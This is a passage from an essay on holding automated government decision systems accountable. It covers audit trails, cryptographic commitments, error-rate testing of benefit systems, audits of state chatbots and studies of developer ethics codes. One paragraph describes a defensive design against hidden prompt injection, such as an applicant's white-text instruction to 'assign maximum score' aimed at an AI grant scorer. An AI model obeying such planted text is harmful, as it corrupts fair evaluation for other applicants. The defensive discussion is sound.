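Other remedies deal with the rules themselves. Citron wants vendors to release their source code, with exceptions for some security systems. Texas had refused to release the design of its benefits system, saying this would reveal confidential client information, but she replied that the rules contained none. She also wants independent policy experts to write test cases with known right answers, such as a person with uneven earnings, and agencies to run them before launch, during implementation and whenever policy changes. Contracts could allow a state to reject any system that failed these tests. Public review boards that include benefit recipients could comment on the design.

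Finally, some decisions should stay with people. Citron would not automate a decision where the law says that an official "may" do something, or allows for extenuating circumstances. She accepts that human discretion brings prejudice, so she would automate decisions where consistency matters more than judgement about a particular case.

Publishing the code could create a problem, because programmers interpret policy all the time and an agency could not hold a public consultation on every interpretation. Citron argues that an agency can correct a plain mistake, such as the income limit for cancer patients, without a consultation. It needs one only when the code adds something new, as the question about beggars arguably did. This distinction leaves many borderline cases, but it's a workable place to start.

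Twelve years later, *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) still described systems that contained wrong rules and cut people's benefits without explanation. Citron had identified remedies but had no power to make agencies adopt them.

### Records from commissioning to consequences

An audit trail records what the software did, but the mistake may have started earlier. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose that organisations keep records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to the effects of its decisions and any later investigation. This approach, which they call reviewability, draws on English administrative law, in which courts examine how officials reached a decision as well as the decision itself.

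In the invented case, an explanation of the software would reveal the division by thirteen. It would not reveal why nobody had caught it. For that, a court or auditor would need records such as these:

- the agency's decision to treat any mismatch in earnings as suspected fraud;
- the requirements it gave the vendor, and the engineers' reason for dividing by thirteen;
- the project manager's decision to drop the test for uneven earnings, and the agency's approval;
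- what caseworkers saw on their screens, and whether they read the letters;
- how many people complained, how many won, and what the agency then changed.

Developers would have to record their design choices as they made them, in a form that an outsider could follow. A forum could then use these records to work out each party's share of the blame.

Cobbe and colleagues point out that companies do not always hide such information on purpose. They use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where staff do not think to record an organisational decision. Disclosing more information doesn't always help, since an organisation can bury the important document among thousands of others. The right record depends on whether a judge, an engineer or a member of the public has to use it.

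They also doubt that the public should have to learn how models work to protect itself. The records are mainly for people who can oversee the system, not necessarily for the person it affects. This differs from Citron's emphasis on notice, but the two are compatible. The claimant needs one clear sentence about the $400, while the tribunal may need the test plan. Neither will help unless someone has a right to obtain it.

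### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Even if the claimant had the source code, she could not be sure that the agency had used that code in her case. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Experts can miss errors in it, as they did with the Heartbleed security flaw, which went unnoticed in public code for two years. With machine learning, the code may show how the system learned but not the rule it derived from the data. Publication can also do harm, for instance by showing tax cheats which entries lead to an audit.

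One proposal is procedural regularity, which means that an agency announces a set of rules and applies them consistently in every case. The agency must set the rules before it knows whom they will affect, and others must be able to reproduce each decision from the rules and the data. If the process includes a random choice, no interested party may control it. Otherwise an official running a visa lottery could repeat the draw until a friend won.

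Announcing that a rule exists need not mean revealing it. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see but nobody can open without the key. In a simplified form, the agency would use it as follows:

1. Before deciding any claims, the agency combines the file containing its rule with a long random number, the opening key. It runs both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters.
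2. It publishes the string in a newspaper or an official journal, which establishes the date. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, or feasibly find a different rule and key that produce the same string.
3. It publishes similar commitments to the data and the result in each case.
4. If a claimant sues, the agency gives the court the rule, her data and the keys. The court repeats the calculation. If the strings match, the agency had that rule on that date and has not altered it since. The court then applies the rule to her data and checks that it gives the result she received.

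This procedure reveals the rule to the court and checks only the cases that come before it. A zero-knowledge proof can cover every case without revealing the rule to anybody. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true and discloses nothing else. In a standard illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball differ in colour. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

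The agency would prove that it knows a rule matching the commitment it published in January and data matching the commitment for this claim, and that applying the rule to the data gives this result. Software can check the proof without access to the rule or the data. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes audit logs that combine commitments with such proofs, so that the public can verify that one policy governed all the decisions. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the idea to secret surveillance orders. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to what they had done and prove that their actions were consistent with one another, without alerting the person under investigation.

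The mathematics has limits. An agency can publish a commitment that it cannot open, or destroy the key, so the law has to penalise an agency that fails to produce a key. A proof about the data shows that the agency used a certain wage figure, but not that the employer reported it correctly. The software in the invented case would pass every check, because the agency fixed the division by thirteen in advance and applied it to everyone.

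### A current design for grant applications

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) says proofs of this kind are still too slow for large language models and proposes a hardware-based method for public agencies that use such models to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring guide secret so that applicants do not write to please the model. Applicants want to know that the agency used the approved model and guide, and that nobody changed the proposal or the score.

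The agency would run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When the environment starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software inside and signs it with a key that an auditor can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The auditor compares the hash with that of the approved version, a check called remote attestation.

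For each proposal, the system then produces a signed and dated record that links the hash of the original document, the hash of the text that the model read, the version of the model and scoring guide, and the evaluation. The record includes both document hashes because the system cleans each file before the model reads it. The cleaning step removes hidden content, such as an instruction to "assign maximum score" that an applicant might have written in white text. It also records anything suspicious, so that an auditor can see what it removed. A human panel makes the final funding decision.

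Bicakci claims only that the record shows which model and guide processed which text, and that nobody altered the output. The record does not show that the score was fair or scientifically sound. The auditor also has to trust the chip manufacturer, which would not be necessary with a zero-knowledge proof.

The design suits grants better than benefits. Researchers compete for limited money, which is a reason to keep the scoring guide from them. A person entitled to unemployment benefit needs to know the rule to show that the agency misapplied it. Proof that the agency had followed a secret rule would not help her answer the accusation of fraud.

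### A right to contest, and when it begins

Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz (2014), in *Big Data and Due Process*, argued for extending due process to predictions, including those made by private companies. A retailer may infer from someone's shopping that she is pregnant without ever seeing a medical record, and privacy rules that govern data collection can miss the harm caused by such an inference. Crawford and Schultz proposed that people affected by a prediction should learn what the company predicted and from what data, and should be able to challenge the prediction before a neutral decision-maker. Under the state action doctrine, constitutional due process generally binds only the government, so legislators would have to create these duties for private companies.

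In *The Right to Contest AI*, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021) asked what a right to challenge automated decisions should contain. American proposals at the time concentrated on governing whole systems before use, and Kaminski and Urban argued for adding an individual right. They distinguished schemes for contesting decisions by how precisely the law specifies the procedure, and by whether it gives people only a procedure or also a substantive right on which a challenge can succeed.

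Two existing laws show how much this matters. Where the General Data Protection Regulation permits a solely automated decision because of a contract or a person's consent, Article 22 lets that person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision, but it sets no detailed procedure for doing so. When a statute authorises the decision, as in many benefits systems, it must also provide suitable safeguards. American law on credit-card bills is much more specific. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days, and it may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. A similar rule for benefits would have let the claimant keep her money while the agency checked her pay slips.

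Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object that people's rights come into play only after a system has harmed them. They argue that a public body that uses algorithms to allocate benefits or housing is governing, and so needs authority from the people it governs. They draw on early modern Protestant political thought, which held that communities must consent to power and may lawfully resist its abuse. Tenant councils, tribal governments and other local institutions could therefore authorise or reject a system in their own domain. An individual could also refuse to submit to a system that imposed moral assumptions on her under the guise of neutrality, and a credible threat of interference would be enough to justify her refusal.

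*Goldberg* already lets people contest a decision before it harms them, by requiring a hearing before welfare payments stop. But that hearing concerns one person's payments, whereas Mei and Broyde would let people contest whether the system should operate at all. This would be an improvement, because no claimant could have appealed against the division by thirteen before it produced a letter. It is less clear who could use the right. Few people know that an agency is planning a system, and a bad calculation of wages is hardly a matter of conscience for anyone. In the invented case, Mei and Broyde's proposal to let representative bodies refuse a system would have been more useful. But it would also let a local majority block a system that helped other people, and courts would still have to decide which institution represents whom.

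### When a fair procedure applies a bad rule

Suppose the agency publishes its rule that weekly earnings equal quarterly wages divided by thirteen. It applies the rule to everyone, sends each person a clear letter and holds a hearing, at which an officer confirms the arithmetic. Critics say due process has then only made the injustice more orderly. Kroll and colleagues agree in part. They concede that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy, and that a mathematical proof that a program matches its specification does not make the specification lawful.

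The reply depends on what is wrong with the rule. If the law requires counting what a person earned in each week, dividing by thirteen misapplies the law, and a hearing officer must be free to say so. Many of the Colorado rules that Citron lists were wrong in this way, because they contradicted statutes or regulations that already protected the claimant. An officer who only checks the computer's arithmetic has not provided the hearing that *Goldberg* requires.

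If legislators really had chosen to average wages over the quarter, the rule would be harsh but lawful, and no hearing would help the claimant. Citron therefore wants public rulemaking as well as better hearings. Someone with uneven earnings could then raise the problem during a consultation, and voters would know whom to blame if officials ignored it.

Some rules will survive public comment and still be unjust. Due process offers no remedy for these, so its supporters have to rely on other law, such as the prohibition of discrimination, or accept that some systems should not exist. A procedure that fixes and records the rule is still useful, because an investigator who cannot tell which rule an agency applied, or whether it applied the same one to everybody, will struggle to show that the rule was unjust. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a summary of the work by Kroll and colleagues, treats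 procedural regularity as a basis for investigating whether a system discriminates or breaks the law.

The larger weakness is that most of these protections start only when someone complains. Citron counts the savings to future claimants once programmers have corrected the code. But people who lost money earlier and never appealed will get it back only if someone makes the agency look for them. This is one reason some lawyers now argue that due process should require agencies to measure their own error rates.

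## The case for testing whole systems and ruling some out

A right to a hearing helps only the people who use it. In the invented case, the claimant would have to realise that the letter was mistaken, find her pay slips and persuade an officer to overrule the computer. Even if she won, the software would still divide other people's wages by thirteen. Supporters of a third approach would have made the agency measure its system's error rate before sending any letters, and keep measuring it afterwards. Some would also have asked whether the agency should have such a system at all.

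Hearings can also come too late for a great many people at once. During the pandemic, California's unemployment agency stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a vendor's fraud software had flagged, about 600,000 of which were legitimate. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites this as one of several failures that followed from using AI in benefits without proper testing. If investigators had first checked a random sample of 400 flagged claims, they would have learned that roughly half were legitimate.

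### A risk that someone has to measure

Under *Mathews*, courts must weigh the risk of an erroneous deprivation. Ho and colleagues argue that nobody can weigh a risk without knowing its size, so an agency that adopts AI for benefit decisions without evaluating it probably violates due process. They draw on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued in 1974 that accurate benefit decisions depend more on an agency's own quality control than on appeals by a few claimants.

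This goes further than the Supreme Court has. In *Mathews* itself, the Court upheld the procedure even though the parties disputed its error rate. Ho and colleagues concede that no existing law contains an explicit, binding duty to evaluate, at least not one that includes a comparison with human staff. Their argument is more convincing about what judges would need in order to apply *Mathews* sensibly than about what judges will order.

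### What 400 decisions can show

Appeals are a poor guide to how often an agency is wrong. Suppose an agency stops 10,000 people's benefits and 1,000 of those decisions are mistaken, so the true error rate is 10%. Two hundred people appeal and 120 win. Successful appeals are 60% of all appeals but only 1.2% of all decisions, and neither figure is close to 10%. The parties in *Mathews* had the same problem with their reversal rates of 58.6% and 3.3%.

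A random sample avoids the problem. The agency draws 400 of the decisions by lot and has experienced staff decide each case again. They should find about 40 errors, and the likely distance between their estimate and the truth is

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ sample size).

If the error rate is 10% and the sample is 400 decisions, the square root is 0.015 and the margin is about 3 percentage points. In 19 samples out of 20, the estimate will fall between about 7% and 13%, whether or not anyone appeals. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so a sample of 400 would be nearly as accurate for an agency that made ten million. Halving the margin would take a sample of 1,600.

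A sample can still miss rare faults. If the division by thirteen spoils one decision in 200, a sample of 400 will contain about two such cases on average, and there is a 13% chance that it will contain none. Testers therefore also need to choose some cases deliberately, such as those of people with uneven earnings. Someone also has to ask for the pay slips, because the claimant's file held a quarterly wage total and her weekly declarations, and a reviewer who read only the file could have repeated the software's mistake.

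The US Department of Labor already runs audits of this kind. Every quarter it has 60 to 100 of each state's unemployment decisions scored for fact-finding, application of the law and written reasons, and it expects 75% of them to pass. Ho and colleagues calculate that states met this standard only 52% of the time from 2010 to 2019. A state that falls short has to write a corrective action plan. States submitted 874 of these in 2022, and many of Washington's were only a few sentences long. The department's only stronger sanction is to withdraw all of a state's administrative funding, which it appears never to have done. In Bovens's terms, the department is a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, but the only serious consequence it can impose is too drastic to use.

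### How often people get it wrong

An AI tool with a 15% error rate may still be an improvement if an agency's staff get 25% of the same cases wrong. Ho and colleagues therefore want agencies to measure the human system first and judge any AI tool against it. They warn that testing only the AI would favour existing systems that nobody has checked.

Their most striking baseline comes from SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme that states administer. They write that 45% of denials in 2023 were improper. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024) gives the official rate as 44.52%, with state rates ranging from 9.34% in South Dakota to 87.10% in Alaska.

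According to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, the 45% figure counts denials, terminations and suspensions in which anything went wrong, including an unclear or late notice, so it isn't the share of people wrongly refused food assistance. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, which is much closer to what *Mathews* means by erroneous deprivation. Even 17% may be slightly too high. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, a denial is valid only if the case record supports the state's reason for it, so some of these households may have been ineligible for a different reason. The procedural faults matter too. In 7% of cases the state sent no notice, which leaves a household little chance of appealing in time.

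None of this depended on anyone appealing. State and federal agencies have measured wrongful denials for years. Each month, states review a random sample of the households they have turned down or cut off, and federal staff check part of that sample, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service.

Measuring these errors has not reduced them. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service put the overall rate at 23% in 2016 and 45% in 2023. Ho and colleagues point out that states face no penalty for a persistently high rate. The federal government focuses more on a separate payment error rate, which leaves out households that a state wrongly refused, as the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) notes. From fiscal year 2028, a state's payment error rate will help determine whether it must pay up to 15% of the cost of benefits, according to Brookings. States will then have a financial reason to avoid overpaying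 people but no equivalent reason to avoid wrongly refusing them, so attaching money to this measure could leave claimants worse off.

Without a baseline, it is hard to say whether a model did well, as a case in Wisconsin shows. The state's unemployment agency had a backlog of 770,000 claims and worked with Google on a model that learned from past decisions. The model could release a claim that was on hold or leave it for staff, but it could not refuse one. It cleared the backlog in a month, and an official said that it "made no mistakes". State auditors found projected weekly error rates of between 5.5% and 26.8%, but there is no error rate for staff on the same claims to compare them with. The agency had tested the model before launch and rejected the auditors' advice to keep testing it.

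### Questions for 25 chatbots

Ho and colleagues also did their own audit. They searched state websites for chatbots that could help people claim unemployment benefits and found them in 25 states. They asked each one the same three questions and counted an answer as helpful if it dealt with the question or linked to a page that did.

| Question | Helpful answers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| How do I file for unemployment insurance? | 14 |
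| What documents do I need to file? | 8 |
| Am I eligible if I quit my job due to health issues? | 6 |

Georgia had said that its chatbot identified requests accurately 99% of the time, but it could not list the documents a claimant needed. New York's chatbot had won an award but answered none of the three questions. New Jersey's responded to the question about documents by saying that pandemic benefits had ended, which might have led someone to think there was nothing to claim. The count is a little strict in places. For example, Texas's chatbot passed the researchers straight to a human agent, which many claimants would prefer.

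Most of these chatbots matched questions to prepared answers. Five used generative AI and did much better, so the researchers gave them eleven harder questions. Indiana's and Mississippi's each got ten right, Florida's nine, Michigan's seven and South Dakota's three. None of the five accepted one question's false assumption that anyone unhappy at work could quit and claim benefits, but they struggled with arithmetic and dates. Florida's chatbot correctly said that a claimant must have earned one and a half times her best quarter's wages, which in the example came to $4,500, but then concluded that $7,000 was not enough.

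The audit was small, and the researchers ran it in July 2025. A current model would be unlikely to make Florida's mistake, but a state may keep an old model for years. The method would work just as well today. Each state could have asked its own chatbot these questions in an afternoon.

Appeals also offer little protection against a chatbot's wrong answers. Someone who reads that she is ineligible may never apply, so she receives no notice and has no decision to contest. American courts rarely hold the government to its employees' bad advice. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), an official had wrongly told a woman that she did not qualify for a benefit, so she did not apply, and the Supreme Court ruled against her. Ho and colleagues expect courts to treat bad advice from chatbots the same way.

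### Fifty years of test calls

Agencies might reply that they can't afford to test everything. Ho and colleagues respond with the example of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, which began answering taxpayers' questions by telephone in 1974. In 1978, a congressional committee asked the government's auditors to find out how many calls got through, how long callers waited and how many answers were correct. A small first audit found that 87% of answers were correct. A later audit found in 1987 that 38% were wrong or incomplete.

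The IRS disputed the auditors' questions and methods, so in 1988 it set up its own programme of test calls. The auditors checked it the following year and found it reliable. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9%, though callers were waiting longer. The agency now reviews a random sample of recorded calls, and for 2023 it reported that about nine in ten answers on tax law were accurate. The questions and methods have changed too much for these figures to show a trend, but the IRS knows roughly how good its advice is. State unemployment call centres have no such programme. In 2021, outside researchers had to make 2,000 calls to government offices to find that fewer than 40% of those to unemployment agencies reached a person.

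Tests of an automated system have to cover how staff use it, which testing the software alone would miss. In 1989, the IRS tried out an "expert system" that told staff which questions to ask a caller, and preliminary results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. The auditors objected that the agency had not checked whether staff used the system properly, or at all. The White House budget office then refused to pay for more until the IRS had tested it further.

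Comparing a chatbot with a call centre raises similar difficulties. People may save their hardest questions for the call centre, which would make its staff look worse than they are. A chatbot may also be useful even if the number of calls doesn't fall. If 15,000 people have a question each month and only 10,000 of them phone, the chatbot may be serving the other 5,000.

### Who could make agencies test

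Ho and colleagues see four ways to turn their argument into a duty:

- **Lawsuits.** Missouri denied food assistance to people for missing an interview that its understaffed phone lines made almost impossible to get. A federal judge ordered the state to report its call waiting times and the share of denials that resulted from missed interviews.
- **Federal regulations.** These would bind the states, but they take a long time to make and come with no money.
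- **Legislation.** A 1998 statute made fair treatment of taxpayers part of how the IRS assesses its staff, which moved the phone-line tests to the centre of its work. Congress could do something similar for benefits, though it often requires evaluations without funding them.
- **Purchasing rules.** An agency could set aside part of a project's budget for testing, give several vendors small trial contracts, and demand a refund if the winner's system performed much worse than promised.

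They think purchasing may be the most promising option, because states buy most of their AI from vendors and have the most leverage before they sign a contract. It would not be enough alone, since a system usually needs testing long after the purchase.

The amount of testing should depend on what a tool does. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, compare software that turns scanned forms into text with software that decides claims by itself. They argue that applying the same safeguards to both would discourage agencies from making harmless improvements and leave claimants waiting in slow, inaccurate systems. They propose that agencies regularly have people check a random sample of a system's outputs, with closer scrutiny for tools that have more influence on the outcome. A benefits agency would then put most of its effort into checking tools like the fraud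 detector in the invented case.

### Correcting every case at once

Automation may make this kind of oversight more effective than it was with human staff. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, imagines one biased official among thousands who decide claims. A court that reverses one of her decisions may not change how she decides later cases, let alone how her colleagues do. But when a court orders an agency to correct an algorithm, the correction applies to every case the system handles from then on. Many people could benefit, since American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 federal inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

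Caputo wants to rebuild judicial review around this possibility. An agency would keep a dossier on each system, with its purpose, data, measured error rates for different groups, known failures and a log of changes. If an update significantly altered who received benefits or why, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effect, because it would in substance have changed the rule. Judges would presume that the software's technical side was reasonable, rather than assess it themselves, if the agency had tested and monitored it to a set standard and an independent auditor had confirmed this. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". Claimants could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed.

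The same property also spreads mistakes, as Citron pointed out, and a correction doesn't help people who have already lost money. Caputo acknowledges that setting aside all of a system's past decisions could leave millions of claims unresolved. The advantage holds only if the agency finds errors early, which is another reason to test before launch.

An audit also cannot settle every question about a system. Caputo warns against "values laundering", in which software makes a political choice, such as how many false accusations to accept, look like a technical one.

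### Systems that should not exist

Some critics think a system can be wrong for an agency even if it passes its tests. Calo and Citron's structural argument starts from the premise that legislatures give agencies power because they have expert staff who can respond to changing conditions. An agency that hands its decisions to software its own staff cannot explain or adjust keeps that power but gives up the expertise and flexibility that justified it. Better notices and hearings would not restore that justification.

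The Wisconsin official who said the model had made no mistakes also said it "taught itself all of the eligibility rules". If benefits offices routinely relied on software to learn the rules, fewer and fewer of their staff would know them well enough to notice when the software had learned one wrong.

Calo and Citron would let agencies adopt new tools, but only those that strengthen the qualities that justify the agencies' authority. Accuracy alone is not enough, because an opaque system could be more accurate than the staff it replaced and still leave the agency unable to govern its own programme. One reply is that the staff's expertise often isn't very good, as the 17% of wrong decisions in food assistance suggests. Another is that experts can do different work. Ho and colleagues would have career officials set the tests, check samples and decide difficult cases and appeals, which would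 keep knowledge of the rules inside the agency.

A Dutch court has stopped a whole system without waiting for individual claimants to appeal. SyRI, short for "system risk indication", let public authorities combine records such as those on work, taxes, benefits and housing to flag people for possible fraud investigation. Civil-society groups sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

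The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to pursue it. But it found that the law failed to strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives, because SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough. The state had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators it used, so the court could not check how the system worked, and people could not defend themselves against risk reports they might not know existed. The court also saw a danger of discrimination, since the authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. It declared that the provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

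The judgment only partly supports the view that some uses should not exist. It did not forbid governments to score people for fraud risk, and a more open law with better safeguards might have survived. It rested on privacy, so it does not carry over easily to American due process. But it shows that a court can rule on a system's design without first finding that the system wrongly flagged someone. Secrecy also hurt the state's case, which failed largely because the state had chosen to withhold information the court needed.

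### The person behind the average

The main objection to testing is that a system's average accuracy doesn't help someone it has wrongly accused. Although the system was right 98% of the time overall, it was wrong every time for people with the same pattern of earnings as the claimant with the $400 problem.

Averages can also hide who is harmed by an improvement. Suppose that staff make 250 mistakes in 1,000 cases and a new system makes 150. The system might correct 200 of the old mistakes but make 100 new ones in cases that staff had decided correctly. The agency has good reason to prefer the system, but 100 people are worse off and each has a legitimate complaint. Separate error rates for different groups would help if the agency had thought of the right groups.

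Supporters of testing reply that tests and hearings serve different purposes. A test can find errors among people who never appeal, and can stop a bad system before it affects anyone. A hearing can bring out facts that only the claimant knows, such as which weeks she worked, and can return her money. Each also improves the other. An officer who knows from testing that half of a system's fraud flags are wrong has less reason to presume the computer is right, and testers can use a run of successful appeals from people with uneven earnings to decide what to check next.

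In practice, agencies have limited budgets, and under *Mathews* an agency could use a good audit result to argue for fewer hearings. A low measured error rate reduces the second factor, which weakens the case for giving anyone a fuller hearing. The reply works only if a good average counts as a reason to run the system, and never as a reason to refuse a hearing to someone who says the system got her case wrong.

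## Do stated principles change what developers do?

The case for principles depends on developers acting on them when no court or auditor is checking. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gave the best-known reasons to doubt that they will. He observed that AI guidelines had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. He argued that these principles owe much of their effect in medicine to arrangements that AI development lacks. Most of that argument still holds in 2026, though the law has changed.

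### What doctors have and developers don't

Doctors and patients broadly want the same outcome, and doctors owe patients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. Developers still owe no general duty of this kind to the people their systems assess. A software company owes its main duty to its shareholders, so a developer who takes a principle seriously often has to bargain with a manager over cost. Mittelstadt thought that a commitment to the public might be implicit when developers build for the state. That seems optimistic for the vendor in the invented case, which promised the agency a working system by a deadline but made no commitment to the claimant.

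Medicine also has a long record of failures. The American Medical Association adopted its first code in 1847, and modern research ethics developed in response to Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study. Mittelstadt found no comparable turning point in AI. There is now at least one candidate, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, partly on the basis of algorithmic risk profiles, and the government resigned over it in 2021. But developers come from many disciplines and rarely meet the people they harm, so a scandal in one country may not change habits in another.

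Mittelstadt also doubted that there were proven methods for turning a principle into software in a commercial setting. Each step from "fairness" to a rule and then to a design requirement needs its own justification. People who think developers learn what a principle means by working with it could agree with this. Developers now have many more tools, such as bias tests and impact assessments, but in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, partly because people can only really establish it after it has occurred.

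The law on accountability has developed the most. In 2019, a negligent doctor could be sued for malpractice and lose her licence, but a computing association could do no more than expel a member, who could still write software. The EU's AI Act now binds companies that make high-risk systems, but the United States has no federal equivalent. In most places, individual developers still do not need a licence.

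The absence of these conditions doesn't prove that principles do nothing, so for evidence Mittelstadt relied on a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies of unethical behaviour at work. It found that merely having a code of conduct made no detectable difference, but that codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. He therefore proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with those who build for the public sector. He also wanted scrutiny of whole companies and their business models, because developers can do only what their employers allow.

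### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional bodies in computing, on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. The researchers asked everyone to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

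Each person then read 11 vignettes, or short dilemmas, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers had adapted many of the dilemmas from questions that programmers had posted online. In one, a developer with unfinished work could copy the data to a personal drive or stay late at the office. Of the 29 students who had seen the code, 27 chose staying late, as did 32 of the 34 who had not.

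The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any vignette. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

Those numbers are alarming, but they don't rule out a real effect. The shares, 43% and 38%, differ by about 5 percentage points, and with groups this small the margin of error is about 19 points either way. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the code making professionals 13 points less willing to cheat, or 24 points more willing. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a vague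 statement of values. It provides little evidence about a company that never mentions ethics.

No vignette study can show what people do at work. Participants in this one faced no deadlines or difficult managers, and they didn't risk discipline for ignoring the code. The study also can't show whether a code helps a developer who has already decided to refuse and needs something to cite. In other respects the conditions favoured the code, since participants had just seen it and could give a principled answer without losing anything. If the code had little effect under those conditions, a values page that an engineer reads once in her first week probably has less.

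The experiment adapted an earlier study of business students, which had also found no significant effect. Several studies in other fields had found fewer unethical choices among people with a code of ethics. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on a larger scale with AI developers.

A side result may be more useful. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Dieselgate story afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not control who knew the story, so the difference may exist only because students who follow the news are more careful. Still, the result fits Mittelstadt's account of medicine, in which remembered disasters give abstract duties a definite meaning.

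### How developers describe their position

For *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* (2025), Schmidt, Bartsch and colleagues interviewed 17 AI developers about what accountability meant to them. Developers who judged actions mainly by their results typically saw accountability as a mechanism for quality assurance. Those who thought mainly in terms of duties tended to see it as a virtue that they and their systems had to live up to.

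The labels match Bovens's, but the first group's "mechanism" is weaker than his. A firm can run quality assurance without answering to anyone outside, and a tester who finds a fault reports it to the same managers who set the deadline. If both kinds of developer had worked on the $400 calculation, one might have asked for a test of uneven earnings because a wrong result is a defect, and the other because accusing an honest person is wrong. Either request would have helped the claimant if the project manager had kept the test.

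*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral study, draws on interviews with nine AI practitioners and a review of documents. Many of the practitioners described limited enforcement of ethical standards and workplaces that supported responsible practice inconsistently. Good intentions at the start of a project weakened as deadlines approached, and people had to justify fairness work to colleagues who measured performance and budgets. Several practitioners wanted standardised oversight, such as the AI Act's, and saw it more as a safeguard than a restriction.

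Nine people are too few to show how common any of this is, and developers have an obvious reason to blame their employers. But better principles would not solve the problem they described. Some already had the principles and wanted somebody with authority to back them up.

### Words and authority at the largest companies

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined how OpenAI talked about ethics from December 2015 to July 2025. They collected 424 of its web articles and 30 of its research publications, counted words linked to 75 concepts and read the passages that mentioned ethics. Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 there were 7 such mentions, compared with 687 of "safe" and its variants and 386 of "risk". The article with the most mentions announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title contained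 the word. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had labelled "Ethics & Safety", 7 used "ethics" in the text.

Wilfley and colleagues see a narrowing of the company's public language, and they discuss it in connection with "ethics-washing", the use of ethical talk to protect a reputation. Word counts are weak evidence about conduct, because a company can use "ethics" on every page without changing a product, and a team can prevent a great deal of harm while calling its work "safety". The counts also include other meanings of a word. "Policy" peaked at 143 mentions in 2017, probably because in reinforcement learning a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its next action. The choice of words may still affect which harms get attention. For example, "risk" doesn't describe very well the injustice of being wrongly refused a benefit.

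In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) defines ethics suppression as occurring when ethical oversight formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions. This can happen without anyone rejecting ethics. A review team may have only an advisory role, receive the product a few days before launch, or share responsibility with so many other departments that nobody can settle an objection. Frimpong compared public documents and reporting on Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and concluded that all four had visible ethics structures with limited power over strategic decisions. His evidence includes Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI.

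The concept is useful to auditors, who can ask when an ethics team last delayed a product. But the evidence that competition causes suppression is weak. Frimpong chose companies that faced heavy competition and had already had public controversies, so he had no calmer company for comparison. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treated it as an example of the same danger. He worked alone from public sources and did no interviews. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also found disagreement and inaction among people fighting human trafficking, where profit matters less.

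### Amsterdam follows the advice

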